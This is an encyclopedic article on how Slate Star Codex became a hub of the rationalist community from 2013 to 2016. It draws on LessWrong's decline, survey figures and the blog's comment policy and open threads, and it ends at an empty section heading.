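# Slate Star Codex as the main meeting place of the rationalist community, 2013–2016

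## Scott Alexander's move from LessWrong to a personal blog

A psychiatrist writing under the pen name Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, a blog on science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future, on 12 February 2013. Over the next few years it became one of the main places where rationalists talked to each other. Their community had gathered around LessWrong, a website about clear thinking, and many of its members also cared about artificial intelligence and effective altruism, the movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, Alexander's introduction to the blog's successor, describes a mostly online subculture trying to tell truth from falsehood with help from probability theory, cognitive science and AI. Before 2013 Alexander wrote on LessWrong under the name Yvain.

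### LessWrong and its rules

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from there to seed LessWrong, a new community blog, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own. Yudkowsky's posts, which members call the Sequences, are a long series of essays on probability and cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement.

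According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, a LessWrong wiki entry that other users later revised, Yudkowsky had tried and failed to teach members of an earlier mailing list to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. He then turned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and came back to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research needed. From 2010 he also published a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and in a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it. At its peak the site had more than 15,000 pageviews a day.

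LessWrong ran on Reddit's code and had a similar voting system. Readers voted posts up or down, which changed both the post's score and the author's running total, called karma. Newcomers needed a small amount of karma before they could post. More serious essays went in a section called Main, and other posts went in Discussion. Smaller remarks went in an open thread, a recurring post where readers could discuss whatever they liked.

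By 2015 many users thought this system was discouraging people from posting. In a LessWrong thread that year, *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, one user complained that the site was drifting towards "posting less stuff and posting it in less visible places", with pieces that would have been featured posts in Main six years earlier now going into open threads. Another described abandoning a draft after thinking of so many possible criticisms within an hour that it seemed hopeless. A third said that having two sections made matters worse. Because a post claims everybody's attention, its author imagines readers comparing it with everything else on the page, so nervous authors post in Discussion instead. Once everyone else does the same, Main empties and authors become anxious about posting in Discussion too.

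Votes also affected what people were willing to argue about. One commenter in the thread described posting as a game in which, for most people, a downvote hurts more than an upvote pleases. In this commenter's view, carefully researched posts are slow to write but seldom lose points, while the votes on a debate are hard to predict, especially when the writer is defending something like neoreaction (an anti-democratic online movement of the 2010s) or radical feminism. The commenter still wanted to keep the downvote, because a site with only upvotes also has bad incentives. Another thought that people who minded downvotes were thin-skinned. These comments come from users who chose to join a discussion of what was wrong with the site, so they are evidence of how voting felt to those users, but little evidence of how many others felt the same.

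LessWrong also had a custom of avoiding political argument. In his 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky warned that people defend political arguments the way soldiers defend their side, so writers who want to teach reasoning do better with other examples. The title became a slogan on LessWrong, but politics was never banned outright. Members occasionally debated it, and those who disliked such debates could skip them. Still, the custom pushed some people out. Several users who leaned towards neoreaction decided that LessWrong was a poor place for the subjects they cared about and started a group blog, More Right. Later, one user made things worse by punishing people for their opinions with downvotes that continued long after the argument had ended.

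### Yvain

Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing as a literary genre, counts Alexander among LessWrong's top writers within a few years of its founding. His posts there, written as Yvain, typically used everyday cases to work through one confusion. "Generalizing From One Example" (2009) is about the habit of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. "Diseased Thinking" (2010) is about arguments over whether a condition such as obesity is "really" a disease. Yvain suggested dropping the word and asking separately about the things people want it to settle, such as whether blame helps and whether treatment helps. A 2012 post describes what he called the noncentral fallacy, in which arguments put something in a category with a bad reputation and work only if the listener doesn't notice how untypical a member it is. One of his examples was calling Martin Luther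 King a criminal. King did break laws, but the reasons people dislike criminals don't apply to him.

Yvain also ran the survey of LessWrong's readers, so by early 2013 he had an audience and some standing on the site. The posts that had earned him both already came close to current controversies.

### From LiveJournal to WordPress

Alexander had also kept a personal blog on LiveJournal for several years, with fiction, humour and poetry among its tags. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that people liked it but that "it was just another Livejournal" and nobody paid it much attention. After he moved to WordPress, the attention grew by orders of magnitude. He thought this was because people now saw "a real blog" that they could discuss as part of the wider conversation. The move is unlikely to explain all of the growth, since Alexander also said in the interview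 that he had published every day for the first year of Slate Star Codex, perhaps the first two. He recommended the same habit to anyone who wants to get good at blogging.

The blog's title is a near-anagram of the pen name Scott Alexander, with a second *s* in place of the *n*. In the first post, "You're Probably Wondering Why I've Called You Here Today", Alexander wrote that the blog had no subject but had an ethos, which he summed up as charity over absurdity. By absurdity he meant the urge to dismiss an opposing view as too stupid to consider. By charity he meant overriding that urge and assuming that if a belief makes no sense to you, you probably don't understand the person who holds it.

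He kept to his intention of having no set subject. In the first week he published a comic story about Abraham Lincoln and posts on the criticisms people make of medical studies, gender identity, and the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The post on gender identity returned to Yvain's old theme of minds unlike one's own. By the end of the year he had reviewed David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest* and Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, a work of moral philosophy, and written about how old people die in hospital.

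### Why a blog of his own

In his 2021 review of Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that most of the people who had gathered around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong left around 2012 to do other things. Some went into AI, some went into effective altruism, and others, himself included, "got distracted" and wrote a few thousand posts on whatever caught their eye. He was joking, eight years after the move, but he did give a reason for it, which was that he wanted to choose his subjects. LessWrong's declared purpose was to refine the art of human rationality, and contributors always had to wonder whether a piece served it. Deku-shrub gives much the same explanation for the prominent writers as a group, who went where they could develop a voice without asking whether it was "within the bounds of Less Wrong".

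The best-known reason is politics, though the direct evidence for it comes from other people. LessWrong users later explained the move partly by Alexander's wish to write about a subject the site had traditionally avoided. Alexander discussed the community's history on Reddit in August 2017, in *Comment on 'A history of the rationality community?'*. An AI-generated abstract of that comment lists political disagreements among the causes of the community's dispersal, along with awkward social dynamics and rival ideas of what rationality was for. This summary is second-hand and concerns the whole community, so it cannot settle why Alexander left. The blog's early posts are better evidence. They don't establish what he intended when he launched it on 12 February 2013, but they show that he soon used it to write about politics. On 3 March, he posted a very long exposition of neoreactionary thought,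 and the next day he posted a theory of what divides the political left from the right.

Other people also argued that a personal blog brought its author more recognition. In the 2015 thread, a regular who had stayed on LessWrong pointed out that Alexander could now write about anything without worrying whether others thought it appropriate, and that readers would remember seeing a post on Slate Star Codex and so remember whose it was. On LessWrong, part of the credit went to the site. Another commenter noticed that the people leaving all went to places they controlled, such as personal blogs and Tumblrs, when they could have started a subreddit or a newer group blog. Alexander's move fits this pattern well, though he may not have thought of it in those terms.

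The evidence about votes concerns Alexander's readers. One user in the thread reported a karma score of +29 for the previous thirty days, with every vote positive, because they had mostly stopped saying anything controversial on LessWrong. They said it in the comments on Alexander's blog instead, where there was no voting. Alexander explained in an open thread on Slate Star Codex that he kept it that way because most readers had told him they did not want Reddit-style votes. He did not say there that votes had driven him off LessWrong, and a writer as popular as Yvain had less to fear from them than most.

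Many other members also left LessWrong, and the community called this scattering the diaspora. By 2015 members were posting on Tumblr, Twitter, Facebook and a number of personal blogs, and some who had become friends offline met in each other's homes. This made the community harder to follow. One long-time reader in the thread had no time to find out where everybody was now posting and felt "left behind". Another had started a digest of rationalist blogs that spring but let it lapse after a few weeks, and a third responded by setting up a subreddit called RationalistDiaspora. People still reposted some of Alexander's essays on LessWrong.

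### The essays that drew readers

Alexander has played down his own part in the blog's early success. In *Why Do I Suck?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had each built up a backlog of ideas that the wider world had not yet noticed, and that he was the best-known blogger sitting around listening to them. This explains where some of the material came from, but it explains the most widely shared essays less well. Several of those are about politics and owe at least as much to the ethos he announced in the first post.

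"Lizardman's Constant Is 4%" (12 April 2013) began with a poll in which four percent of Americans said lizardmen were running the Earth. Alexander thought most of them had answered out of carelessness, politeness, anger or amusement. If so, about four percent of the answers in any poll may be insincere, and a finding of a few percent may mean nothing. He suggested that pollsters add an absurd question and discard the responses of anyone who says yes to it.

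In March 2013, Alexander set out the neoreactionary case as persuasively as he could. The "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" (20 October 2013) attacked that case claim by claim, including the claim that traditional monarchies had been safer and more stable than modern democracies. Journalists later cited his essays as explanations of the movement. Probably few of the people he was arguing with had been regulars on LessWrong, since 28 of 3,060 respondents to a 2016 survey of its users called themselves neoreactionary.

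In "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup" (30 September 2014), Alexander argued that people pride themselves on tolerating groups they never disliked, while hating neighbours who differ from them in politics and taste. The essay also gave many of his readers a name for themselves, the "grey tribe", meaning libertarian-leaning people who liked technology and fitted neither of the two large American camps.

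Alexander's "The Toxoplasma of Rage" (17 December 2014) argues that the most divisive examples of a cause get the most publicity because supporting a doubtful case proves loyalty in a way that supporting an obvious one cannot. In his account, activists therefore take up the doubtful cases, opponents respond, and the quarrel spreads the story. He used this to explain why PETA, the animal-rights group known for provocative campaigns, is so much more famous than the milder Vegan Outreach.

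On 1 January 2015, Alexander posted "Untitled", a defence of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom feminist writers had criticised for a blog comment about his unhappy adolescence. The post brought Alexander to Aaronson's attention, but Aaronson wrote in *Can blog posts nourish the soul?* that this was "almost immaterial" to his admiration for Alexander, which by then rested largely on Alexander's fiction.

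### Dates to the end of 2016

- **30 July 2014.** Alexander publishes "Meditations on Moloch", a long essay on failures of cooperation that also takes in AI.
- **14 March 2015.** Readers in several cities hold parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Alexander advertises them in Slate Star Codex's *OT16 Avada Threadavra* (2015) and says he will try to get to the Detroit one, which about twenty people plan to attend.
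- **28 December 2015.** Alexander begins *Unsong*, a novel in weekly instalments on a site of its own.
- **2016.** The wiki's history of LessWrong describes a community "far less active than it once was", while Alexander goes on posting.

Alexander opened a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 21 January 2021 and gave its welcome post the same title as the first post of 2013.

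## Was the blog the community's centre, and did it weaken LessWrong?

By 2015 LessWrong's users were arguing about how Alexander's blog had affected their site. Some thought readers had simply followed the site's best writer. Others thought the blog was drawing readers away from a forum that a single author could not replace. In November 2016 Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, argued that the community no longer had a centre anywhere.

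### What each side argued

Some years later, one LessWrong user argued that the blog had become the community's centre because communities gather around dependable sources of good writing, and very few people can produce a lot of it. Once Yudkowsky went quiet and Alexander moved to his own blog, the user said, LessWrong's intellectual energy moved with Alexander. A commenter had put it more bluntly in 2015, saying that people cared about LessWrong mainly because those two posted there, and that it would not recover unless it found writers as good. If that is right, changing the voting system or merging the sections would have achieved little.

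The 2015 thread *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex: Harm Reduction* raised the opposite complaint. It grew out of worries at Event Horizon, a shared house of rationalists and effective altruists in Berkeley. Newcomers could post on LessWrong, which gave anyone with a good idea a reason to write it up. That reason weakened as attention shifted to Slate Star Codex, where newcomers could only comment on what Alexander had written. The opening post also blamed his dominance for putting off other good writers, while good posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for the charity-minded part of the community, went unread.

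The post suggested that Alexander open his blog to other writers, that the Effective Altruism Forum grow into a second centre, or that LessWrong turn Main into a section for veterans and Discussion into one for newcomers. It described these as bad solutions, thought up in five minutes to provoke better ones. Commenters agreed that the first was a bad idea. One said it would ask Alexander to give up a private resource for a public good, when he still had a LessWrong account and could post there whenever he wanted a group blog. The Effective Altruism Forum's administrator found it plausible that discussion had become too fractured, but thought Alexander had a winning formula and should not change it. By then his articles were getting thousands of shares, and the *New Statesman* had republished his work.

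In another reply, a user questioned whether the blog was a rationalist hub at all. The user wrote that Alexander reasoned carefully about whatever interested him but wasn't writing about rationality, and that readers who wanted his principles had to extract them themselves.

In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Salamon argued that humanity's survival depended on some very good thinking, including about AI safety, and that the community could help only if its members built on each other's work. That required what she called a single conversation, in which people reply to one another, share terms, rely on arguments they have already settled, and either take into account or answer any error that someone points out. It also required a set of posts that everyone was expected to have read, which LessWrong had once supplied. By 2016, she wrote, five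 rationalists in a room could not assume they had all read the same posts, and no site existed where enough upvotes would reliably get a piece read and answered.

This test is much stricter than popularity. A blog with several times the readership of any rival could still fail it if readers replied only in the comments and nobody built on their replies.

Not all the commenters on Salamon's post missed the old canon. One said that telling people to "read the sequences" had saved a lot of time with those who turned up asking whether anything was real. Another replied that objectors often did look, but found their objection already raised and unanswered in the old comments, and that overusing the phrase made LessWrong look like a cult.

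### The 2014 map

Alexander had already drawn a map of the community in *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*, posted in September 2014. He named three models for it: Julia Galef's map of ideas in the San Francisco Bay Area, a neoreactionary blogger's "Dark Enlightenment Roadmap", and the map of the Internet from the webcomic xkcd. His looked like a map from a fantasy novel, with blogs and organisations as cities, and most of the labels were links.

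Effective altruism had an island on the map. Local meetup groups and rationalists on Tumblr each had a continent, and Twitter, fiction, Christianity and "postrationality" had territories. A "Giant Wall Which Must Never Be Removed" separated neoreaction, which had a castle, from social justice. Boxes around the edge linked to places outside the community that exchanged many ideas with it. Alexander sized each city by its site's Alexa rank (a commercial estimate of web traffic), by its number of followers if he had no rank, and otherwise by "wild guess". Twitter and Tumblr had too many people to include them all, so he chose mostly at random from those he knew about.

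Readers left 167 responses, many of them corrections. Several were about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, because the map put it next to the fiction. One reader was amused to see MIRI as "the capital of Fictionland", and another thought its position was unfortunate. Aris Katsaris defended the placement, saying that MIRI belonged in a wild region between fiction and mathematics where people extrapolate the far future.

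An anonymous reader asked why Alexander's map placed neoreaction and Unequally Yoked, a Catholic blog, in rationalist territory. The answer was that both talked to rationalists often and considered the movement important in forming their ideas. Another reader found the social justice blogs harder to explain. Someone else pointed out that a map with plenty of neoreaction and no social justice would have badly misled outsiders about the politics of Alexander's circle, though nobody in that exchange seriously thought he had added either for appearances. Ozy Frantz, whose own blog had many rationalist readers, noted that the map included Alexander Kruel and the Tumblr writer Nostalgebraist, so writers did not have to agree with the rationalist consensus to be included.

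The map's distances and sizes were harder to defend. One reader asked what they were supposed to show. Another noticed that Rational Altruist and Reflective Disequilibrium, two very similar blogs, were far apart, and a third guessed that a shared border meant a shared subject but not necessarily agreement. A reader who thought Melbourne should be at least as large as New York used yet another measure, how active and cohesive its meetup was. One of the meetup's organisers estimated that the city had about fifty rationalists.

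The map is good evidence of whom Alexander counted as part of the conversation in 2014, including people who disliked each other and people who disliked rationalism. It cannot show which site was the centre, because a traffic rank and a follower count have no common unit and the map doesn't record who read or answered whom. The responses are better evidence on that point, since a Melbourne organiser, the author of the fan fiction *Friendship is Optimal* and several people familiar with neoreaction's internal feuds all argued under one blog post about where they belonged.

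### Where people were reading in 2016

The best figures on readership come from a survey that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents. Earlier surveys had been aimed at LessWrong, and this one deliberately included the diaspora. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* lists the communities in which people said they were active. Of the 1,950 who answered, more named Slate Star Codex than LessWrong and Tumblr combined. These were the eight largest:

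| Community | Active respondents | Share of those answering |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| Reddit's r/rational (fiction) | 274 | 14% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 13% |
| Reddit's r/SlateStarCodex | 244 | 13% |
| Reddit's r/HPMOR (Yudkowsky's novel) | 230 | 12% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |

Reading was even more concentrated than taking part. In the same survey, 1,137 people, 64 percent of those who answered, called themselves regular readers of Alexander's blog. The next most popular blog on the list, Frantz's Thing of Things, had 363 regular readers. Yudkowsky's Facebook page had 325 and LessWrong had 239. Another 642 people read LessWrong sometimes, so it still had an audience.

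The sample was not random, and the blog's lead depends partly on where people heard about the survey. The organiser took the doubled turnout of 3,083 as a sign that the community had migrated and had not shrunk, but turnout is a poor guide to the community's size. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* gives the earlier totals as 1,636 in January 2014 and 1,503 in January 2015, and the survey after the doubled turnout got about 300. The community can hardly have doubled and then lost nine-tenths of its members. The blog's lead is probably too large for recruitment alone to explain, though its exact size is unreliable.

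The survey also partly supports Salamon's argument. Only 23 percent of respondents had read all or almost all of the Sequences, down five points from 2014. Thirty-six percent had read less than a quarter, including 10 percent who had never heard of them. The Sequences were therefore not a canon that most respondents shared. Alexander's regular readers had a body of recent essays in common, which was part of what Salamon wanted. But they didn't expect someone who disagreed with an essay to write a reply of equal standing that everyone would also read.

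One reader's comments on LessWrong in December 2016 show how separate the two audiences could be. The reader, who worked in machine learning, had followed a link from Alexander's blog, where they liked reading and commenting. LessWrong put them off. They were not convinced that AI risk was very important, and the site's appeals on the subject reminded them of missionaries at the door. They also thought that most important discussions touch on politics. A LessWrong regular replied that it is very hard to turn loosely related blogs into a site where people are expected to know more over time.

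### Who could contribute

The "Harm Reduction" complaint was right about the blog's rules. Alexander decided what appeared as a post, and everyone else could only comment. How much this harmed the community depends on how many people had written posts on LessWrong, and the survey suggests few had. About 12 percent of respondents had ever written a top-level post there, and 3.5 percent had written one in Main. More than half had never registered an account. For most respondents, who only read, the choice between a forum and a blog made little practical difference.

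A small group of writers can matter a great deal, though. Alexander himself became known by posting on LessWrong as Yvain, and Slate Star Codex offered new writers no similar route. They could start their own blogs, as many did, but they had to find their own readers. One participant in the 2015 thread thought this scattering had perhaps reduced the amount of good writing, as well as making it harder to find.

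The blog did send some readers to LessWrong. 241 respondents, nearly 12 percent, said they had found LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, more than had found it through Reddit, Hacker News and search engines combined. They may not have stayed long, since 85 percent of all respondents had not commented on LessWrong in the past year.

### When LessWrong began to empty

LessWrong's traffic began to fall about a year before Alexander's first post on Slate Star Codex in February 2013, so the blog did not start the decline. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, a post based on Google Analytics data that Vipul Naik obtained from the LessWrong contributor Kaj Sotala, describes a general fall in traffic from early 2012. The data run from 26 February 2009 to 3 January 2017 and record 52.2 million pageviews in 19.7 million sessions, an average of about 18,000 pageviews a day.

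Pageviews are an imperfect measure of a community because many come from people outside it. The three most viewed posts in LessWrong's history were "Don't Get Offended", "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination". Their titles suggest that readers looking for self-help found them through search engines. One person responding to the traffic figures interpreted them as showing that pageviews were still at least as high as in 2010, even if commenting had fallen. Another noted that LessWrong's traffic was still five to ten times that of the Effective Altruism Forum.

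Activity by logged-in users is closer to what people meant when they said the site was dying. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by a member of the team that later rebuilt LessWrong, found that most measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or slipped slowly until 2015. It calls the period that followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Both sets of figures show that the blog didn't start the decline, but it may have made it worse, because the steepest losses came when Alexander's readership was already large.

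The main rival explanation is that LessWrong declined because its top writers left for other projects. A former contributor who had left for MetaMed, a medical research company, gave this account. Yudkowsky went to work on AI at MIRI, Salamon started running CFAR, and others joined those or other organisations. LessWrong's *Rationalist movement*, a wiki page last properly edited in December 2017, also says that the departure of Yudkowsky and other top writers triggered the wind-down, and calls Slate Star Codex the largest single point of engagement in what remained. According to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, Yudkowsky mainly wrote fan fiction from about 2013.

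This explanation fits the early dates better than the blog does. It also covers Alexander, whose blog was another project that took a popular writer off the site, though he was neither the first to leave nor obviously the most important. His departure did directly affect the number of comments per post, which *History of LessWrong some data graphics* (2018) shows falling slowly. In a discussion of it, a member of the rebuilding team gave Alexander's move as the main reason the average had not risen since the relaunch. His posts had always drawn enormous threads, which now took place elsewhere.

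Users commenting on Salamon's post blamed the site as well. One wrote in a long comment that nobody knew who owned LessWrong or was in charge of it, since Yudkowsky had left without handing it over. This user said the site had lost Alexander, whose blog "now dwarfs LW", because of its custom against politics, and had lost Robin Hanson at the start because it insisted that writers publish on the site itself. The same user complained that the code was a mess and that the name had become an embarrassment, partly because of Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. Another user thought the damage came from newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without having read the Sequences.

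The 2016 survey had no direct question about why people had left, but respondents could describe in their own words what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak. The most common complaints about its ideas were narrow scholarship (20 mentions) and arrogance (16). The most common complaints about its community were that it was unwelcoming and too theoretical (12 each). These counts are small for a survey of three thousand people, and the one person who sorted the answers into categories warned that the sorting was rough. Respondents were evenly split on politics. In a successor site, 23 percent wanted more of it, 24 percent wanted less, and the rest were content. So the custom of avoiding politics may explain why Alexander left, but it doesn't look like the main reason readers stayed away.

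People were much clearer about what would bring them back. Only 13 percent of those who answered ruled out returning, and the organiser summed up the others' conditions as "Content, content, content." That supports the view that readers follow good writers. The organiser suggested that Alexander was best placed to reunite the community, by inviting guest posts and expanding under the Slate Star Codex name, though he would need a team to run it.

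### Rebuilding LessWrong

The revival went ahead without him in charge. In the comments on her post, Salamon proposed giving one person authority over LessWrong's rules, software and fundraising, and nominated Vaniver, a moderator who already had technical control of the site. She offered to approach those who could transfer power, including Yudkowsky, MIRI and the head of Trike Apps, the firm that maintained the software. Many commenters agreed. Vaniver delayed accepting so that others could suggest alternatives.

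They disagreed about what to build. The person who wrote the long list of complaints wanted to archive LessWrong and replace it with a page of links, like Hacker News, because "Strong writers enjoy their independence" and would never come back to a shared blog. This would have moved the discussion but left Alexander's essays where they were. Satvik Beri also wanted links, but he wanted to set firm standards, merge Main and Discussion, and give more weight to votes from highly rated users.

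The campaign visibly increased traffic by the first days of 2017, though *LessWrong analytics* describes the increase as small compared with the fall since 2012. Before the relaunch, the old site came close to being frozen as a read-only archive. The new site, LessWrong 2.0, opened in public beta on 20 September 2017. It kept original posts and gave some users' votes more weight than others'. On 28 October it published Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which the team had requested to attract people initially.

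By May 2019, according to *Data Analysis of LW*, the number of people posting each month had returned to about three-quarters of its historical level, and more new users were voting and reading while logged in than ever before. Commenting had not recovered. In the 2018 discussion of the activity charts, one long-standing user missed the days when hundreds of comments arrived daily and he had to write his own software to keep up.

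## How the comments and open threads worked, and how good they were

Slate Star Codex's *OT49*, a post with no set topic, drew 1,144 comments in May 2016. Each reply appeared indented under the comment it answered. The site had no voting, so popularity did not affect the order of comments. Readers who wanted voting could install a browser script that added it on their own screens. Another script, by the commenter Bakkot, hid everything by users the reader didn't want to see.

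Alexander regularly picked a comment of the week. In Slate Star Codex's *OT14* (2015) he chose a joke. Some libertarians were auctioning the dedication of their book on markets, and Topher Hallquist suggested buying it and dedicating the book to Lenin, with the line about hanging capitalists with the rope they sell. Other commenters put in money. In OT49 he chose explanations of mutational load, the build-up of slightly harmful mutations in a population. One was by Rosalind Arden, who had written some of the papers Alexander cited in his post on the subject.

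### Rules and bans

Alexander set out his comment rules in 2014 in *The Comment Policy Is “Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite”*, which another forum later adopted as its own policy. He started from a saying that people should speak only words that are true, necessary and kind. The saying is supposedly Sufi but really comes from a book of Victorian verse. Alexander required comments to meet two of the three conditions.

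Each pair covered a different kind of comment. A controversial or speculative comment might not be true, so it had to be kind and on topic, and it had to add more to the discussion than the resulting fight would take away. Anger and sarcasm were allowed only against opinions that were plainly wrong, on evidence everyone accepts, and harmful enough that a milder reply would not do. A remark that didn't matter much had to be both true and kind. Threats and most slurs failed because they were neither kind nor necessary. Alexander thought the policy "pretty lax". He noticed that it would even admit a spambot that praised his writing, so he banned spam separately. Astral Codex Ten later adopted the same policy.

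The policy left a lot to Alexander's judgement. In a LessWrong discussion, *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a commenter pointed out that Alexander openly ran a "Reign of Terror", a joking name for banning people at his own discretion. But he kept a public register of bans and marked each warning in red in the thread where he gave it. The commenter wanted LessWrong to be at least as open.

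In Slate Star Codex's *OT35* (2015), Alexander asked readers to stop reporting every comment by people they disliked, because it didn't get anyone banned and he had to clear each report by hand. He also filtered certain words. In an April 2016 open thread, a reader complained that people got round the filters with Harry Potter references and ciphers. Another replied that the filters at least made it harder to search the blog for damaging quotations. By February 2019, when he wrote Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread*, he was moderating more than 2,000 comments a week on his own.

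### Open threads

Alexander introduced what seems to have been the first open thread on Slate Star Codex with "Let's try this and see what happens". He allowed any topic except race and gender, which he ruled out in capital letters because "that never helps". He was still ruling them out in February 2015, when Ozy Frantz hosted a parallel thread for both. When a reader asked in OT14 about dysgenics, the supposed genetic decline of a population, someone told them to post in Ozy's thread, but several others answered. In November 2015, Alexander's announcements for OT35 no longer mentioned the ban, and readers were arguing about racial bias in police shootings.

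The open threads kept growing. OT14 drew 642 comments and OT35 drew 890, and by OT49 Alexander was looking for ways to reduce the crowding. He had considered a separate forum, but few readers wanted one. On 22 May 2016, in *OT50*, he adopted a scheme proposed by a reader, Douglas Knight. A public thread would still appear every second Sunday, and hidden threads, which readers could reach only through a tag, would appear on Wednesdays and the other Sundays. This raised the number of open threads from one to four a fortnight.

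OT50 has 899 comments. After Alexander's announcements, the first commenter offers a tool that tracks how well a person's predictions match their stated confidence. The second asks how psychologists design the mazes they use to test executive functioning, and gets a pun about executives' pay but no answer. Others post links about Botox and cigarette filters, or ask whether someone in a safe state should vote for a third party. A reader reports that Gawker's chief executive suspected a technology billionaire of funding lawsuits against the site, and that by evening the billionaire had turned out to be Peter Thiel.

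The longest of these early exchanges began when a reader called benwave linked an article that cast doubt on Donald Trump's working-class support. Peter, who is British, replied with six numbered points, one of them that richer Americans tend to vote Republican. HeelBearCub objected that income mattered less than Peter thought. They exchanged exit-poll figures until it became clear that they were disagreeing about what "working class" meant. Peter thought asking whether the working class was in the middle class was like asking how many short people were tall. HeelBearCub thought Americans used "working class" to describe a kind of work and "middle class" to describe an income. John Schilling then argued that America had always had a class system and had spent two centuries denying it. Nobody changed sides, though HeelBearCub wondered in the end whether they were in "vehement agreement".

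### Measuring the commentariat

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader's entry in the blog's review contest, tested whether the comments had got worse. It used 2,460 posts and about 1.8 million comments from Alexander's two blogs, starting in 2013. Some 24,500 people had commented, about 40 percent of them only once. The commenter Deiseach had written 20,685 comments and Schilling 11,607, both more than Alexander's 11,249.

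The average number of comments per post started low, rose steeply in 2014 and 2015, and peaked in April 2016. It then fell to between 400 and 600 and stayed there for three years. The peak came well after the period people usually call the blog's best, since most of the essays readers remember best date from 2014.

Volume is a poor measure of quality, so the reviewer also tried to measure depth of discussion, willingness to discuss sensitive subjects, politeness and complexity of thought. For depth, the reviewer counted how many comments came before a typical comment in its chain, and how many comments got no reply. The share without replies was lowest in 2016. That is decent evidence that people were answering each other, though two people repeating themselves at length would also produce a deep chain.

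The measure of sensitive subjects is weaker. The reviewer drew up a list of words and calculated the share of comments containing any of them, which ranged from about 6 to 14 percent, with a rough peak in 2016 or 2017. This can show that a subject came up, but not whether anyone said something unpopular about it. The search also matched "transport" and "transparent", because it included any word beginning with "trans".

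To measure politeness, the reviewer used a neural network trained to recognise toxic comments. Its average score, which the reviewer reads as the chance that a person would find a typical comment toxic, fell over the blog's life from a high of about 4 percent in 2013 to about 1 percent in 2021. It spiked in October 2013, apparently when neoreactionaries arrived from elsewhere to argue under one post. All the scores are low, and the difference between them is small in practice. A sardonic comment about Catalonia's hopes of independence scored 1 percent, and a blunt one telling someone why they had been fired scored 4 percent. The network can detect insults, but it would miss someone politely misrepresenting an opponent, which is a worse failing under the principle of charity that Alexander announced in his first post. The data also exclude "You Are Still Crying Wolf", his late-2016 essay on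 Trump and racism, because he had deleted its comments for being too toxic.

Complexity was the hardest to measure. Comments in 2017 were the longest and most repetitive, and had the most long words. The reviewer had expected good comments to have a varied vocabulary. When the results showed the opposite, the reviewer suggested that commenters were defining terms and sticking to them, as one did in a long explanation of a computer science problem. Commenters also did this to some extent in the OT50 exchange about class. But the reviewer decided that repetition was a virtue only after seeing the results, so it is hardly independent evidence that the comments were good. The overall score, which puts the best years at 2016 to 2018, depends partly on that decision.

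### Why the numbers turned in 2016

The reviewer thought the new schedule of open threads was the most likely cause of the fall in comments per post, and that Trump made it worse. The schedule fits the dates well, since the fall began in May. If readers had a fixed amount of time for commenting, four open threads a fortnight would spread it more thinly. Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 73.5*, a later hidden thread that asked people to avoid culture war topics, drew 331 comments. The public threads did not obviously shrink, and *OT56*, from August 2016, has 1,062 comments, more than OT50.

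April's peak is also partly due to Alexander publishing fewer posts that month than in any other, probably because he was travelling. The same commenters had fewer posts to comment on.

In the replies on Astral Codex Ten, several regulars said the open-thread schedule was enough to explain the fall. One of them, who had run a series of long posts in the open threads during 2017, wrote that when a new thread appeared every few days, people stopped checking the old one, so more comments went unanswered. The same person suspected that the long comments of 2017 came from a fashion for writing miniature essays, which faded when the series moved elsewhere. The reviewer then removed the open threads from the data and found the same pattern, with more noise. Averaging in extra threads therefore can't fully explain the fall, but the new schedule could still have changed how people behaved across the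 blog.

The case that Trump caused the turn is weaker. He came up in about 11 percent of all comments in January 2017, a larger share than the pandemic had in its first months. The reviewer thought commenters had learned to argue well about gender and feminism, then lost those habits when Trump crowded out every other subject. But mentions of him peaked nine months after the turn. The reviewer also compared the rise of "Trump" on a graph with the decline of "SJW" (social justice warrior, a mostly hostile term for left-wing activists), and admitted that the decline matched the rise of Harambe, a gorilla whose shooting became an internet joke, just as well.

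A third possible reason for the fall in the blog's comments is a rule about culture war topics on r/slatestarcodex, the Reddit forum that a reader had set up to discuss the blog. According to the review, Alexander asked in February 2016 for all such topics to go into a single thread there. If the rule had caused the fall, comments should have dropped at once, but they rose until April. In Alexander's 2019 account, the forum's moderators made the rule because arguments about Trump, gender and race were taking over the forum, and he was an honorary moderator at the time. In that version, the rule never applied to the blog's comments, which would explain why it had no visible effect on them.

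### The dispute over quality

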